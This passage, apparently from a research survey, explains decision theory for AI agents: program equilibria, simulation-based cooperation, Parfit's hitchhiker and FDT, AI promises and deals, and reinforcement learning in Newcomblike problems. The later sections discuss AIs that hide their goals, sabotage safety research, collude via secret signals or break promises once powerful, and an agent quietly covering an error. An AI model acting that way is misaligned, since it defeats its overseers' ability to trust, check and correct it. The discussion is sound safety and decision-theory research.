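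A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse such a program, called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though it might seem that each would first have to prove what the other could prove, without end. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which *Embedded Agency* also discusses. Suppose we can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof. Then, by the theorem, the statement does have a proof.

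Let P be the statement that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. If P had a proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, making P true. The code is enough to prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and both copies find it and cooperate. A real program can't search forever, but Critch and colleagues show that two copies still cooperate if they search through long enough proofs. A program that is going to defect can't exploit DupocBot, because no sound proof could show that that program will cooperate.

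*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks results of this kind with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It also studies programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged in a simulated population in which successful programs spread. If the programs know nothing about each other, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both players defect.

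Simulation can also lead to cooperation if the programs sometimes stop simulating. In 2019, Oesterheld devised a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both players submit this program, the chain of simulations almost certainly ends when one run cooperates without simulating. Every run above it then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. With ε at 1%, the chain is about 100 runs long on average. A player who instead submitted a program that always defects would get 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. That averages 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation whenever ε is below one half.

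These solutions don't depend on whether EDT or CDT is right. Each player chooses a program before the other program reads it, so the choice causes the other program's response. By contrast, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* points out that cooperating only because two agents resemble each other generally requires accepting the case for one-boxing.

Some researchers have begun to use language models in such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs and observed cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret the other side's code approximately, to get around the practical difficulties of the classical approach.

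### Simulating the whole interaction

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* studies a device that simulates both agents together and shows them the result before they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation. After watching it, the real agents know that they aren't in the simulation and that their choices can no longer affect each other, so they defect. The simulated agents have no reason to cooperate either, because the real agents will defect whatever the simulated ones do.

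The device helps if the simulated agents can use it too. Each time they do, there is a small chance, say 1%, that it won't run another simulation and the agents have to act at once. The agents one level up see these choices on their screen and then act, watched by the agents above them, and so on until the real agents have seen the whole series. Only the real agents' choices earn anything, and all the agents care only about that outcome. No agent can tell from what it sees whether there is another level above it.

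Suppose every agent cooperates unless it has seen someone defect. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, defecting raises its payoff from 2 to 3. If it is simulated, every agent above it sees the defection and defects too, which lowers the real payoff from 2 to 1. Defecting therefore has a 1% chance of gaining 1 and a 99% chance of losing 1, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever the chance of another simulation is at least one half.

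The paper proves that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, where the chance of another simulation is the chance of another round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last. Results about repeated games therefore apply to it, including the "folk theorem", by which almost any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if another round is likely enough and every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This holds for any number of players.

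The folk theorem also allows bad outcomes, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, one agent has to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations it has seen is divisible by ten. The paper argues that people would probably use the device only if they all expected to gain from it, because each would have to hand the decision to an agent that the device could simulate.

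Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also breaks down if everyone knows the maximum number of simulations. Agents that had seen the maximum number would know they were real and would defect. Agents that had seen one fewer would know that any agents that had seen more would defect, so they would defect too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, as it does in a repeated game when people know in advance how many rounds they will play.

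### When one side is human

The results about trust games carry over to a person and an AI agent, because only the agent has to be simulated. The shop owner doesn't have to reveal her reasoning, because the company can work out from her incentives how often she is likely to check.

The person needs to know that the agent she simulates is the one she will deal with. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that a supplier could provide fake source code, change the code afterwards, or refuse to share it to protect trade secrets. Similarly, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argued in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (August 2025) that a developer's tests before release are informative about later use to the extent that the agent behaves as if it cannot tell testing from use.

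Results about mutual prediction don't apply directly here, because an AI agent can't read a person's code or run a copy of her. If she played the prisoner's dilemma against DupocBot, it would find no proof that she would cooperate, so it would defect even if she had firmly decided to cooperate. She could promise to cooperate, but the agent couldn't check the promise by simulating her.

She can get around this by letting a program act for her. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to give generously to a charity if the other does too. Each authorises a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 and sends her a program that decides the amount. Cecile can simulate the programs even though she can't simulate Alice and Bob themselves, so she runs the two programs through a series of joint simulations and donates the amounts they choose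 in the real runs.

Organisations can do something similar without software. Critch and colleagues note that one company can read another's bylaws, much as one program reads another's code. Their results assume that each organisation can fully see the other's actual procedures, but an organisation's written rules may not match what its staff do.

Even where the theorems apply, real people may check an agent more or less often than the equilibrium requires, because the theorems describe ideally rational players. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) proposes measuring trust by how often someone declines to pay to check another agent's actions. It suggests experiments in which people receive advice from an AI system and can pay to verify it. By a similar measure, the shop owner trusts the agent half the time. If simulation became cheaper, the agent would be more honest, but her measured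 trust would stay the same.

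## A person who must judge whether an AI agent will keep a promise

The shop owner in the trust game could pay to find out what the agent would do with her stock. Someone who accepts a promise may have no such test, because the promise falls due after the other side has what it wanted. Decision theorists study this problem through Parfit's hitchhiker, a case the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Barnett quotes Parfit's wording in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver nearby a great reward, which he can pay only when they reach his home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

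Yudkowsky and Soares give the case specific numbers. A driver will take a dying traveller from the desert to the city only if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she leaves him behind, he loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

### Why CDT and EDT refuse to pay

Once the traveller is in the city, paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so CDT recommends keeping the $1,000. EDT recommends the same, because he already knows that the driver rescued him and paying would give him no further evidence about her prediction. A traveller who follows either theory can work this out in the desert, so he can't honestly say that he will pay, and the driver will probably leave him there.

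Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. Being in the city corresponds to seeing the $1 million in the box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Yet many people who would take both boxes would pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because people imagine dying in a desert or betraying a rescuer. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that are this sensitive to the story.

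Suppose the traveller can sign an order that makes his bank pay the driver if the traveller reaches the city. Whether he should sign depends on when he gets the chance.

| When the traveller decides | CDT | EDT | Updateless policy-based theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the driver judges him | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| After she judges him, before he learns her verdict | Don't sign | Sign | Sign |
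| After the rescue | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

In the first row, signing causes the driver to expect payment. In the second, she has already decided, so signing can only cost him $1,000, but it is still good evidence that she judged that he would pay. In the third, that evidence has no value either. FDT in its standard form still recommends paying, because it selects the policy that would have had the best results, counting the possibility of being left behind.

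If the traveller were a program, the driver might have made her prediction by running a copy of it in a simulated city. The program then couldn't be sure the city was real, and CDT could recommend paying for the same reason it can recommend one-boxing.

### How accurate the driver has to be

Let V be the value of the rescue, c the payment, and R the driver's accuracy, and count being left behind as zero. She rescues a payer with probability R, and he then keeps V − c. She rescues a non-payer by mistake with probability 1 − R, and he keeps all of V. Being a payer is the better policy when

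R × (V − c) > (1 − R) × V,

which is when R exceeds V / (2V − c).

| Payment as a share of the rescue's value | Accuracy above which it is better to be a payer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50025 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.91 |

The first row uses Yudkowsky and Soares's numbers. If the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, someone who would pay gets $989,010 on average, and someone who wouldn't gets $10,000. If the payment is as large as the value of the rescue, paying isn't worthwhile however accurate the driver is.

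The driver may be better at recognising one kind of traveller than the other. If she is right about payers with probability R₁ and about non-payers with probability R₂, being a payer is better when R₁ × (V − c) exceeds (1 − R₂) × V. A driver who picks up everybody has R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0, so the condition fails for any positive payment, and FDT gives the traveller no reason to pay her.

The driver also needs to know how common payers are. Suppose she judges 90% of payers and 90% of non-payers correctly, but only 10 travellers in 100 are payers. She picks up 9 of the 10 payers and 9 of the 90 non-payers, so half of her passengers refuse to pay. Her judgement can therefore be accurate enough to make honesty worthwhile for the traveller even when the trip isn't worthwhile for her.

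### The dispute over FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares's first argument for paying is that CDT and EDT would both have the traveller sign a commitment like the bank order beforehand. If binding himself is rational, they argue, so is predictably acting as if he had, which also saves the trouble of arranging it. Their second argument is that a rational agent should never expect information to hurt it. EDT fails this standard, because a traveller following it would pay not to learn the driver's verdict until he had decided about the money. They put most weight on a third argument, that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want, and say it would be strange if people had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from those they love.

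Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the worry that FDT treats every correlation as something an agent can control. A person who follows CDT would bind herself in advance to one-boxing, but not to giving up smoking in the smoking lesion case. They explain that a predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, while a lesion doesn't. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working on the same sum, whose answers must agree if both work properly. But if both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

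Critics can accept that payers do better than non-payers but object that a disposition can be worth having even though it leads to an irrational act. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives the example of a law under which the government tortures everyone who believes FDT, to show that success depends on who hands out the rewards. It quotes a reply that someone could invent such a law against any theory, and that FDT does best in fair problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hitchhiker's case fair for the same reason as Newcomb's problem: the driver cares only whether the traveller will pay, not how he decides.

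Schwarz doubts that winnings favour one-boxers. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon gives the million to agents who are disposed to take both boxes, and he sees no relevant difference between this demon and the original one. Topper (2020) simulated competition between agents following different theories, and reports in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that FDT performed well. That result measures success, so it doesn't refute the view of critics who deny that success is the test of a rational act.

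The objection is stronger when following the policy does the agent serious harm. In the philosopher William MacAskill's case Bomb, a predictor who is almost never wrong puts a bomb in the left-hand box only if she expects the chooser to take the right-hand box, which is empty and costs $100. The chooser can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. FDT still recommends taking that box and dying, because people with that policy almost never find a bomb there and they save $100. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, MacAskill considers advice of this kind a decisive objection to FDT, and Schwarz calls it "insane".

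In another case, Procreation, a man would be miserable with children, but his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* objects that people who follow CDT remain childless and are happier. Heighn, who defends FDT there, replies that the case is unfair to FDT. That reply is harder to defend here than in the torture example, because the father's choice depended on what his theory recommended, not on a dislike of the theory.

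Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains why he thinks the account is wrong. He had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because serious problems remained after an earlier round of review.

One solution is to read FDT as a theory of which commitments to make, as *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes. The traveller should then commit himself in advance to paying, and it matters less whether an uncommitted person should pay. Some defenders of causal decision theory take a similar position. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who accept that it can be rational to bind oneself in advance and equally rational to refuse later if one hasn't.

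Barnett uses a causal theory of policies to defend paying the driver. In this theory, an agent's policy is the earliest physical thing that carries out its decision procedure, such as an AI system's original source code. The code causes both the prediction and the later act, so evaluating the policy requires only ordinary causation, without FDT's "logical" changes. The theory recommends paying because it ignores what the agent has observed since the code was written. Suppose a psychologist tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he will give the agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that the agent would give him $5 on tails. The coin lands tails. The theory still recommends handing over the $5, because it ignores the result of the toss, and before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in this particular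 case, and supports it by pointing to the usefulness of reliable assurances in cases like the hitchhiker's.

A driver can decide whom to pick up without settling any of this. She needs to know whether a traveller will pay, but not whether he would do so because of FDT, a bank order or a sense of honour. If an AI system told her that it prefers FDT, as some language models do, that would not be enough, because an agent that would not pay could say the same.

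### A promise from an AI that will outgrow its makers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or would bring a loss. A commitment is credible when others believe the agent will follow through. For example, an AI system could become more trustworthy by credibly committing to erase any private information it receives.

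In the most ambitious proposal, people would release an AI, allowing it to become a superintelligence far more capable than any person, in return for its promise to give them a large share of the universe's resources. The release corresponds to the rescue, and the resources correspond to the payment. If keeping the promise means giving up half of what release is worth to the AI, then keeping it is the AI's better policy only if people judge such systems correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

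*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against making the bargain. Its first reason is that AIs are unlikely to have anything like human honour. On the usual account, people benefit from keeping promises because others will deal with them again. Evolution couldn't easily produce an instinct that tracked those distant benefits, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. Training an AI system works differently and probably wouldn't produce the same shortcut. Even people often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans.

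The essay's second reason is that a superintelligence would have no practical motive to keep its promise. Nobody could punish it, and people couldn't have told beforehand whether it was the kind of AI that would keep its word. The essay compares people to a buyer who can't tell a working used car from a broken one. The price is $8,000, and the car is worth $10,000 to him if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so he should buy only if it is at least 80% likely to work. If half the sellers are honest, a buyer who judges both kinds of car equally well has to be right at least 80% of the time. If only one in ten is honest, he has to be right about 97% of the time. Dishonest sellers who notice that he can't tell the difference will also offer more broken cars.

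The essay is consistent with FDT, which favours paying a driver who can tell whether the traveller will pay and gives no reason to pay one who can't. The essay also describes how two AIs that could read each other's code might hold each other to a bargain, using a program called FairBot that, like DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. People can't read a neural network that way. An AI could offer them tools for checking its intentions, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked.

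Desperation makes the problem worse. Suppose a company expects a reckless competitor to release a lethal superintelligence within two months, and its own AI offers to stop that in return for freedom. The company has little to lose by accepting. But if the company would have accepted the offer from any AI, it is like a driver who picks up every hitchhiker, and the AI can later reason that its trustworthiness did not affect its release.

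### An agent that is honest with everyone

*Honorable AI* proposes a similar bargain but relies on a different motive. People would find or make an AI of roughly human ability that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They would then offer to free it if it promised to destroy all attempts to build other powerful AIs for 1,000 years and to leave humans half the universe.

The argument assumes that the AI never lies and that it can change itself into an agent that will do what it has decided to do. When people offer it a bargain, it can say yes only if that is true. If it prefers the bargain to no deal, it commits itself to paying and then truthfully says yes. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether people could have caught a lie, so such an agent would pay even a driver who had no skill at judging travellers.

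*Honorable AI* claims that these traits are far more natural than others people might hope to give an AI, such as human values or a lasting willingness to accept correction. Some humans already have them, whereas an alien mind would be very unlikely to share human values by chance. But it also raises the concern that most people would break such a promise to aliens, and that those who would keep it may need to have thought about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker first. The commitment would also have to survive an enormous amount of learning and self-modification.

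Dishonest AIs would also say yes, as *Honorable AI* acknowledges, so people could not tell from the promise alone whether an AI was honest. They would still have to predict what it would do, but the plan has them judge its character rather than one future act. That could be easier, because they might observe its character for years before making the offer, though only while the AI was weak. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares a weak AI's promise to one made by a four-year-old, which few people feel bound to keep as adults. That comparison has less force against an AI chosen because it can bind its later self, but people would have to establish that it can do this without ever having seen it do so on such a scale.

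Being able to make binding promises can also expose an agent to threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls commitment "dual-use" because it could also help AI systems with extortion and brinkmanship. *Honorable AI* gives the example of a kidnapper who makes an honest victim promise him half of their income for life. It proposes that the agent should follow the policy it would have wanted others to know about in advance, accepting fair offers and refusing unfair ones.

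Barnett describes a researcher who has read an AI's source code and can threaten it. She can release a virus that costs each of them $150 unless the AI pays her $100, but she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. An agent that follows CDT would pay once the virus was out, since $100 is less than $150, so she releases it. An agent that follows Barnett's policy-based theory would refuse, and the researcher, having read its code, does not release the virus. The policy that leads an agent to keep promises to the driver therefore also deters blackmail, provided the other side predicts the agent correctly.

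This is a problem for *Honorable AI*, which proposes a speech in which people tell the AI that they will eventually pause its world if it declines. An AI that refuses to honour promises made under threat could decide that this promise was one of them. The author thinks the terms are fair enough for an honest agent to accept, but whether humans received their half would depend on the agent's own standard of fairness.

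### Smaller deals with weaker systems

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers AIs that hide their goals from their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects its developers to replace it with a more capable model, which may not share its goals. It might therefore prefer a modest but likely payment to an attempt at sabotage.

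The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it had been deceiving people, report security holes, stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal the signals its instances use to collude. The trustees would invest most of the money until investigators with better tools could examine old records and determine whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

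These deals avoid much of the driver's problem. If the AI points out a security hole, engineers can check it before anyone pays. If the payment depends on a later investigation, honest work now helps cause the payment, so CDT and EDT can both recommend it. Even *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* allows that weaker AIs may keep deals. Its main objection applies to an AI that becomes too powerful for the investigation to matter.

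Redwood takes its account of the remaining barriers from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 study of why states go to war when both would be better off with a settlement:

- Each side has private information. An AI that admits to hidden goals in order to negotiate may find that its developer simply retrains it.
- Both sides may want something that they cannot divide. Redwood thinks this is rare.
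- Either side may be unable to commit itself to keeping the agreement. Redwood considers this the central bottleneck, mainly because people may struggle to make promises that an AI can believe.

A larger offer can compensate for an AI's doubt that people will pay. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, they have to offer five times what it would accept from someone it fully trusted. But an implausibly large offer gives the AI a reason to be suspicious.

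It is also unclear who would be making the promise. One instance of a model may agree to a deal that other instances have no information about, and a model may behave as though it had different goals in different settings. Redwood suggests putting a summary of the agreement into later prompts, or training the model on documents about it. Neither would help if the model had no stable goals that the payment could serve. Redwood therefore proposes paying only AIs that actually were scheming and could help, with possible exceptions where paying would set a good precedent.

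Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small deal that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic offered the language model Claude 3 Opus. They tested whether it would stop deceiving them if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, an objection also earned up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. It accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to Fish did. The experiment shows that an offer can affect what a model does, but gives little evidence that payment was the reason.

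Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer points out that an AI that learned of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme more and keep the evidence. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that confessing could leave the AI worse off anyway, since developers may respond by modifying it or withdrawing it from use.

### When the AI must judge the people

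Once the AI has helped, people are in the traveller's position. They have what they wanted, and keeping their promise can't make the help more useful. The AI therefore has to predict beforehand whether they will keep their word. It can't run copies of them, so it has to rely on records of how they have treated AI systems and on what they tell it.

An AI agent has good reasons to doubt a developer's offer. Developers control much of what an AI sees, and they often place it in invented situations to find out how it behaves. An offer of money for a confession could be another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests three policies. Developers would never stage fake versions of deals they might later want to make. They would choose a string of text and never lie to an AI in any conversation containing it. They would also compensate any AI that had helped people at the expense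 of its own interests, especially if someone had deceived it. An AI that believed this last promise could act as though an offer were genuine even when it wasn't sure.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated administrators could place statements between "honesty tags", and software would remove the tags from everyone else's messages. An officer would review every recorded use each quarter and publish a report. The company would include internal records about the tags in the model's training data where practical, and would not filter out records of violations. It would also keep the weights of every model it deployed, so that it could compensate the models later.

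These rules would give an AI better records for predicting the company's behaviour, but a company that controls the training data could still fake them. Forethought answers that advanced models may be able to recognise genuine online discussion of the policy, or may think that a company is unlikely to bother to fake it. The draft also allows false statements between the tags when testers need to check that a model can withstand arbitrary inputs and no filter can keep the tags out. The company would first have to train that model not to trust tagged statements.

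Solving one of the two prediction problems can also make the other harder. To learn whether an AI would keep a promise after gaining power, developers could make it believe that it had gained power and watch what it did. This would give people some of the driver's ability to judge the traveller. But an AI that knew about these tests would have more reason to suspect that a real offer was another test. Under Redwood's first proposal, developers would give up some of these tests to keep offers of payment credible, but they could still stage opportunities for an AI to seize power.

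## An agent trained by reward while it is being predicted

Developers usually train an AI agent rather than write a decision theory into it. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. If someone is also predicting the agent, its choice between one box and two can depend on who calculates the reward and what they can see when they calculate it.

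### An agent and its overseer

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent whose only aim is a high score from an overseer, which may be a person or a program. After the agent acts, the overseer estimates how good the outcome is by the designer's standards and gives the agent that estimate as its score. Oesterheld assumes the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

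Both the agent and the overseer can reason evidentially or causally. Let U be the value of the outcome, a the act, and o anything else the overseer observes. An evidential overseer gives the score

E[U | a, o],

which is the expected value of the outcome given the act and the observation. A causal overseer gives

E[U | do(a), o],

which is what it would expect if someone had set the act from outside. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected score, and it can calculate that expectation in either way too. The system therefore contains two decision theories, and they may disagree.

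Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with and uses that amount as the score. The overseer doesn't have to estimate anything, so its decision theory doesn't affect the score. An agent that follows EDT expects a score of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, because it expects to score 1,000 more that way whatever the opaque box contains.

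Now suppose the overseer never sees the money. In Oesterheld's version, someone covertly invests the winnings in whatever the designer values, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at

0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

and two-boxing at

0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

A causal overseer always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing. If it initially thought the box was equally likely to be full or empty, it scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000.

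The agent's own decision theory makes no difference here. Its score depends only on its act, not on anything the predictor did, so the score it expects after an act is also the score the act would cause. An agent that follows CDT will take one box if its overseer is evidential, even if it believes that one-boxing leaves $1,000 behind, because it is maximising its score and not the money.

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Choice |
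|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | Either | One box |
| The money | CDT | Either | Both boxes |
| Only the act | Either | EDT | One box |
| Only the act | Either | CDT | Both boxes |

Oesterheld analyses only these two extremes, but the same numbers can be used to work out the cases in between. Suppose the overseer checks the money with probability v and otherwise scores the act alone. For a CDT agent with an evidential overseer, one-boxing scores 799,000 points more than two-boxing when the overseer doesn't check and 1,000 fewer when it does, so the agent should take one box if v is below 0.99875. An EDT agent with a causal overseer should take one box if v is above 0.00125. Because the prizes are so unequal, the agent should take one box at nearly every value of v if either it or the overseer reasons evidentially.

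### What a causal overseer should report

A causal overseer that sees only the act will estimate the winnings at $101,000 after the agent takes both boxes, because causalists also expect the opaque box to be empty in that case. If it uses that estimate as the score, the agent will take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To get the agent to take both boxes, the overseer has to give two-boxing a score of 501,000, even though it believes the result is worth about a fifth of that.

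An evidential overseer has trouble when it does see the money, because an agent that follows CDT will then take both boxes. Oesterheld advises developers who want the overseer's theory to prevail to have the overseer assign the score before it learns anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow training. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, the developer has to make sure that the agent and the overseer follow the same theory.

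In the hospital example, suppose the managers forecast the scheduling agent's choice correctly 80% of the time, and a reviewer scores the agent by the number of extra patients. If she waits until the end of the following week and counts them, an agent that follows CDT will correct its error quietly. If she instead scores the agent on Friday night, before the managers announce anything, she has to estimate the number. If she estimates it evidentially, she will give reporting the error a score of 160 and correcting it quietly a score of 41, so the same agent will report it.

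Oesterheld's model covers a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a policy. It also assumes that the agent already understands how its actions relate to its score. An agent in training has to learn this from its rewards.

### Environments that respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that start without such an understanding. It begins with self-driving cars. Suppose a developer has a car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably gets better results. Once thousands of these cars are on the road and always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut the cars off. Journeys take longer, and careful driving loses some of its safety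 benefit. The experiment correctly measured the value of driving carefully for a day, but left out the effects of a reputation for careful driving.

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, the next situation and the reward depend on the agent's current situation and action. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, both can also depend directly on the agent's policy, including the probability with which it chooses each action.

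Their Newcomb problem uses small prizes. The visible box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
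|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more in every row, yet the best policy is always to take one box.

This predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not how its random choice will turn out. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic for AI systems, because they can at least act pseudo-randomly and anyone with the source code can work out or sample the probabilities. If the predictor could instead foresee each act with a fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing would pay more on average, so a learner would learn to take one box. A learner with no decision theory can therefore end up behaving as EDT recommends when the prediction tracks each act, and as CDT recommends when it tracks only the probabilities.

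### Why learners settle only on ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of what each act is worth. In a one-step problem, the learner updates the estimate for the act it has just taken by

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward,

where the learning rate α determines how much weight the latest reward gets. It usually picks the act with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by trying another.

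Such a learner can't settle on one-boxing. If it did, the opaque box would nearly always be full, so whenever the learner explored by taking both boxes, it would receive 15 instead of 10. Its estimate for two-boxing would rise above its estimate for one-boxing, and it would switch. It can settle on two-boxing, because the opaque box is then nearly always empty and exploring one-boxing earns nothing. It then earns 5, half of what the best policy would earn.

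The general theorem applies to a learner that comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimates, and whose estimates become accurate for its policy if that policy converges. Any policy such a learner converges to must be ratifiable, as two-boxing is. If some other act were better given the policy, its estimate would eventually be higher than those of the chosen acts, and the learner would move away from the policy. Three standard methods, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, meet the accuracy condition if the learner never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and small changes in its policy don't cause sudden jumps in how the environment responds.

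A learner that stops exploring can do better. The theorem then requires only that the acts it takes are equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same act. An agent that happened to start with one-boxing and never tried anything else would keep earning 10.

Even an exploring learner may take one box most of the time without settling on it. Soon after it switches to two-boxing, it finds that two-boxing now yields a reward of 5, less than its stored estimate of about 10 for one-boxing, so it may switch straight back. Bell and colleagues also prove conditions on the long-run frequency of each act, and these don't exclude a learner that almost always takes one box but keeps switching briefly to two. The theorem therefore rules out one-boxing as a stable end point, but it doesn't show that every learner will end up two-boxing.

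The same result applies when a learner plays against an opponent that samples its moves from the learner's own policy, independently of the learner's moves. If the game is symmetric, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner can therefore settle only on defection, although it would do better with a policy of cooperating. In a coordination game where both players get 2 for matching on a, 1 for matching on b and nothing otherwise, always playing a and always playing b are both ratifiable, so a learner could settle on b and earn half of what it would earn by settling on a.

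### Learning that never settles

In Death in Damascus, a learner may never settle on a policy. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

An ε-greedy learner can't adopt that policy, because it always gives most of the probability to the act with the higher estimated reward. Suppose it goes to its current favourite 95% of the time. If the favourite is Damascus, Death is nearly always there, so the average reward is 0.5 for going to Damascus and 9.5 for going to Aleppo. The estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo becomes the favourite, Death follows, and the estimates reverse again. The learner's average reward during this cycle is 0.95. Over a long period it may visit the two cities equally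 often, but at each moment Death knows which one it favours.

"Softmax" learners give each act a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, so they can settle on a mixed policy. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, the learners reliably found this policy if they shifted slowly enough from trying every act to choosing the one with the highest estimate.

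Smooth probabilities don't always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a "Repellor Problem" with three acts, in which the only ratifiable policy is to pick each act a third of the time, and proved that softmax learners almost surely never converge. They suspect that softmax learners also fail to converge in a form of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities. An agent that always played rock would always draw, but a learner would discover that paper beats rock, then that scissors beats paper, and so on. In their experiments, ε-greedy learners went through this cycle more and more slowly.

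Another learning rule does better against Death. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies Hedge, a rule that gradually shifts probability towards acts that have done well. Mandal evaluates the whole series of policies that Hedge produces instead of the latest one. The series is stable if no fixed policy would have earned more on average in the environments it brought about. Mandal proves that Hedge approaches a local form of this stability no matter how abruptly the environment responds.

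When the agent faces only one situation, as in Death in Damascus, the local form is equivalent to the full one. A stable series in that problem must earn 5 on average, because in any series, always choosing one of the two cities would have earned at least that much. In problems with several situations, the full form can be unattainable, since a different policy might lead the agent into situations that its current policy rarely reaches. Stability also doesn't guarantee a good result. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, a series is stable only if the agent takes both boxes throughout.

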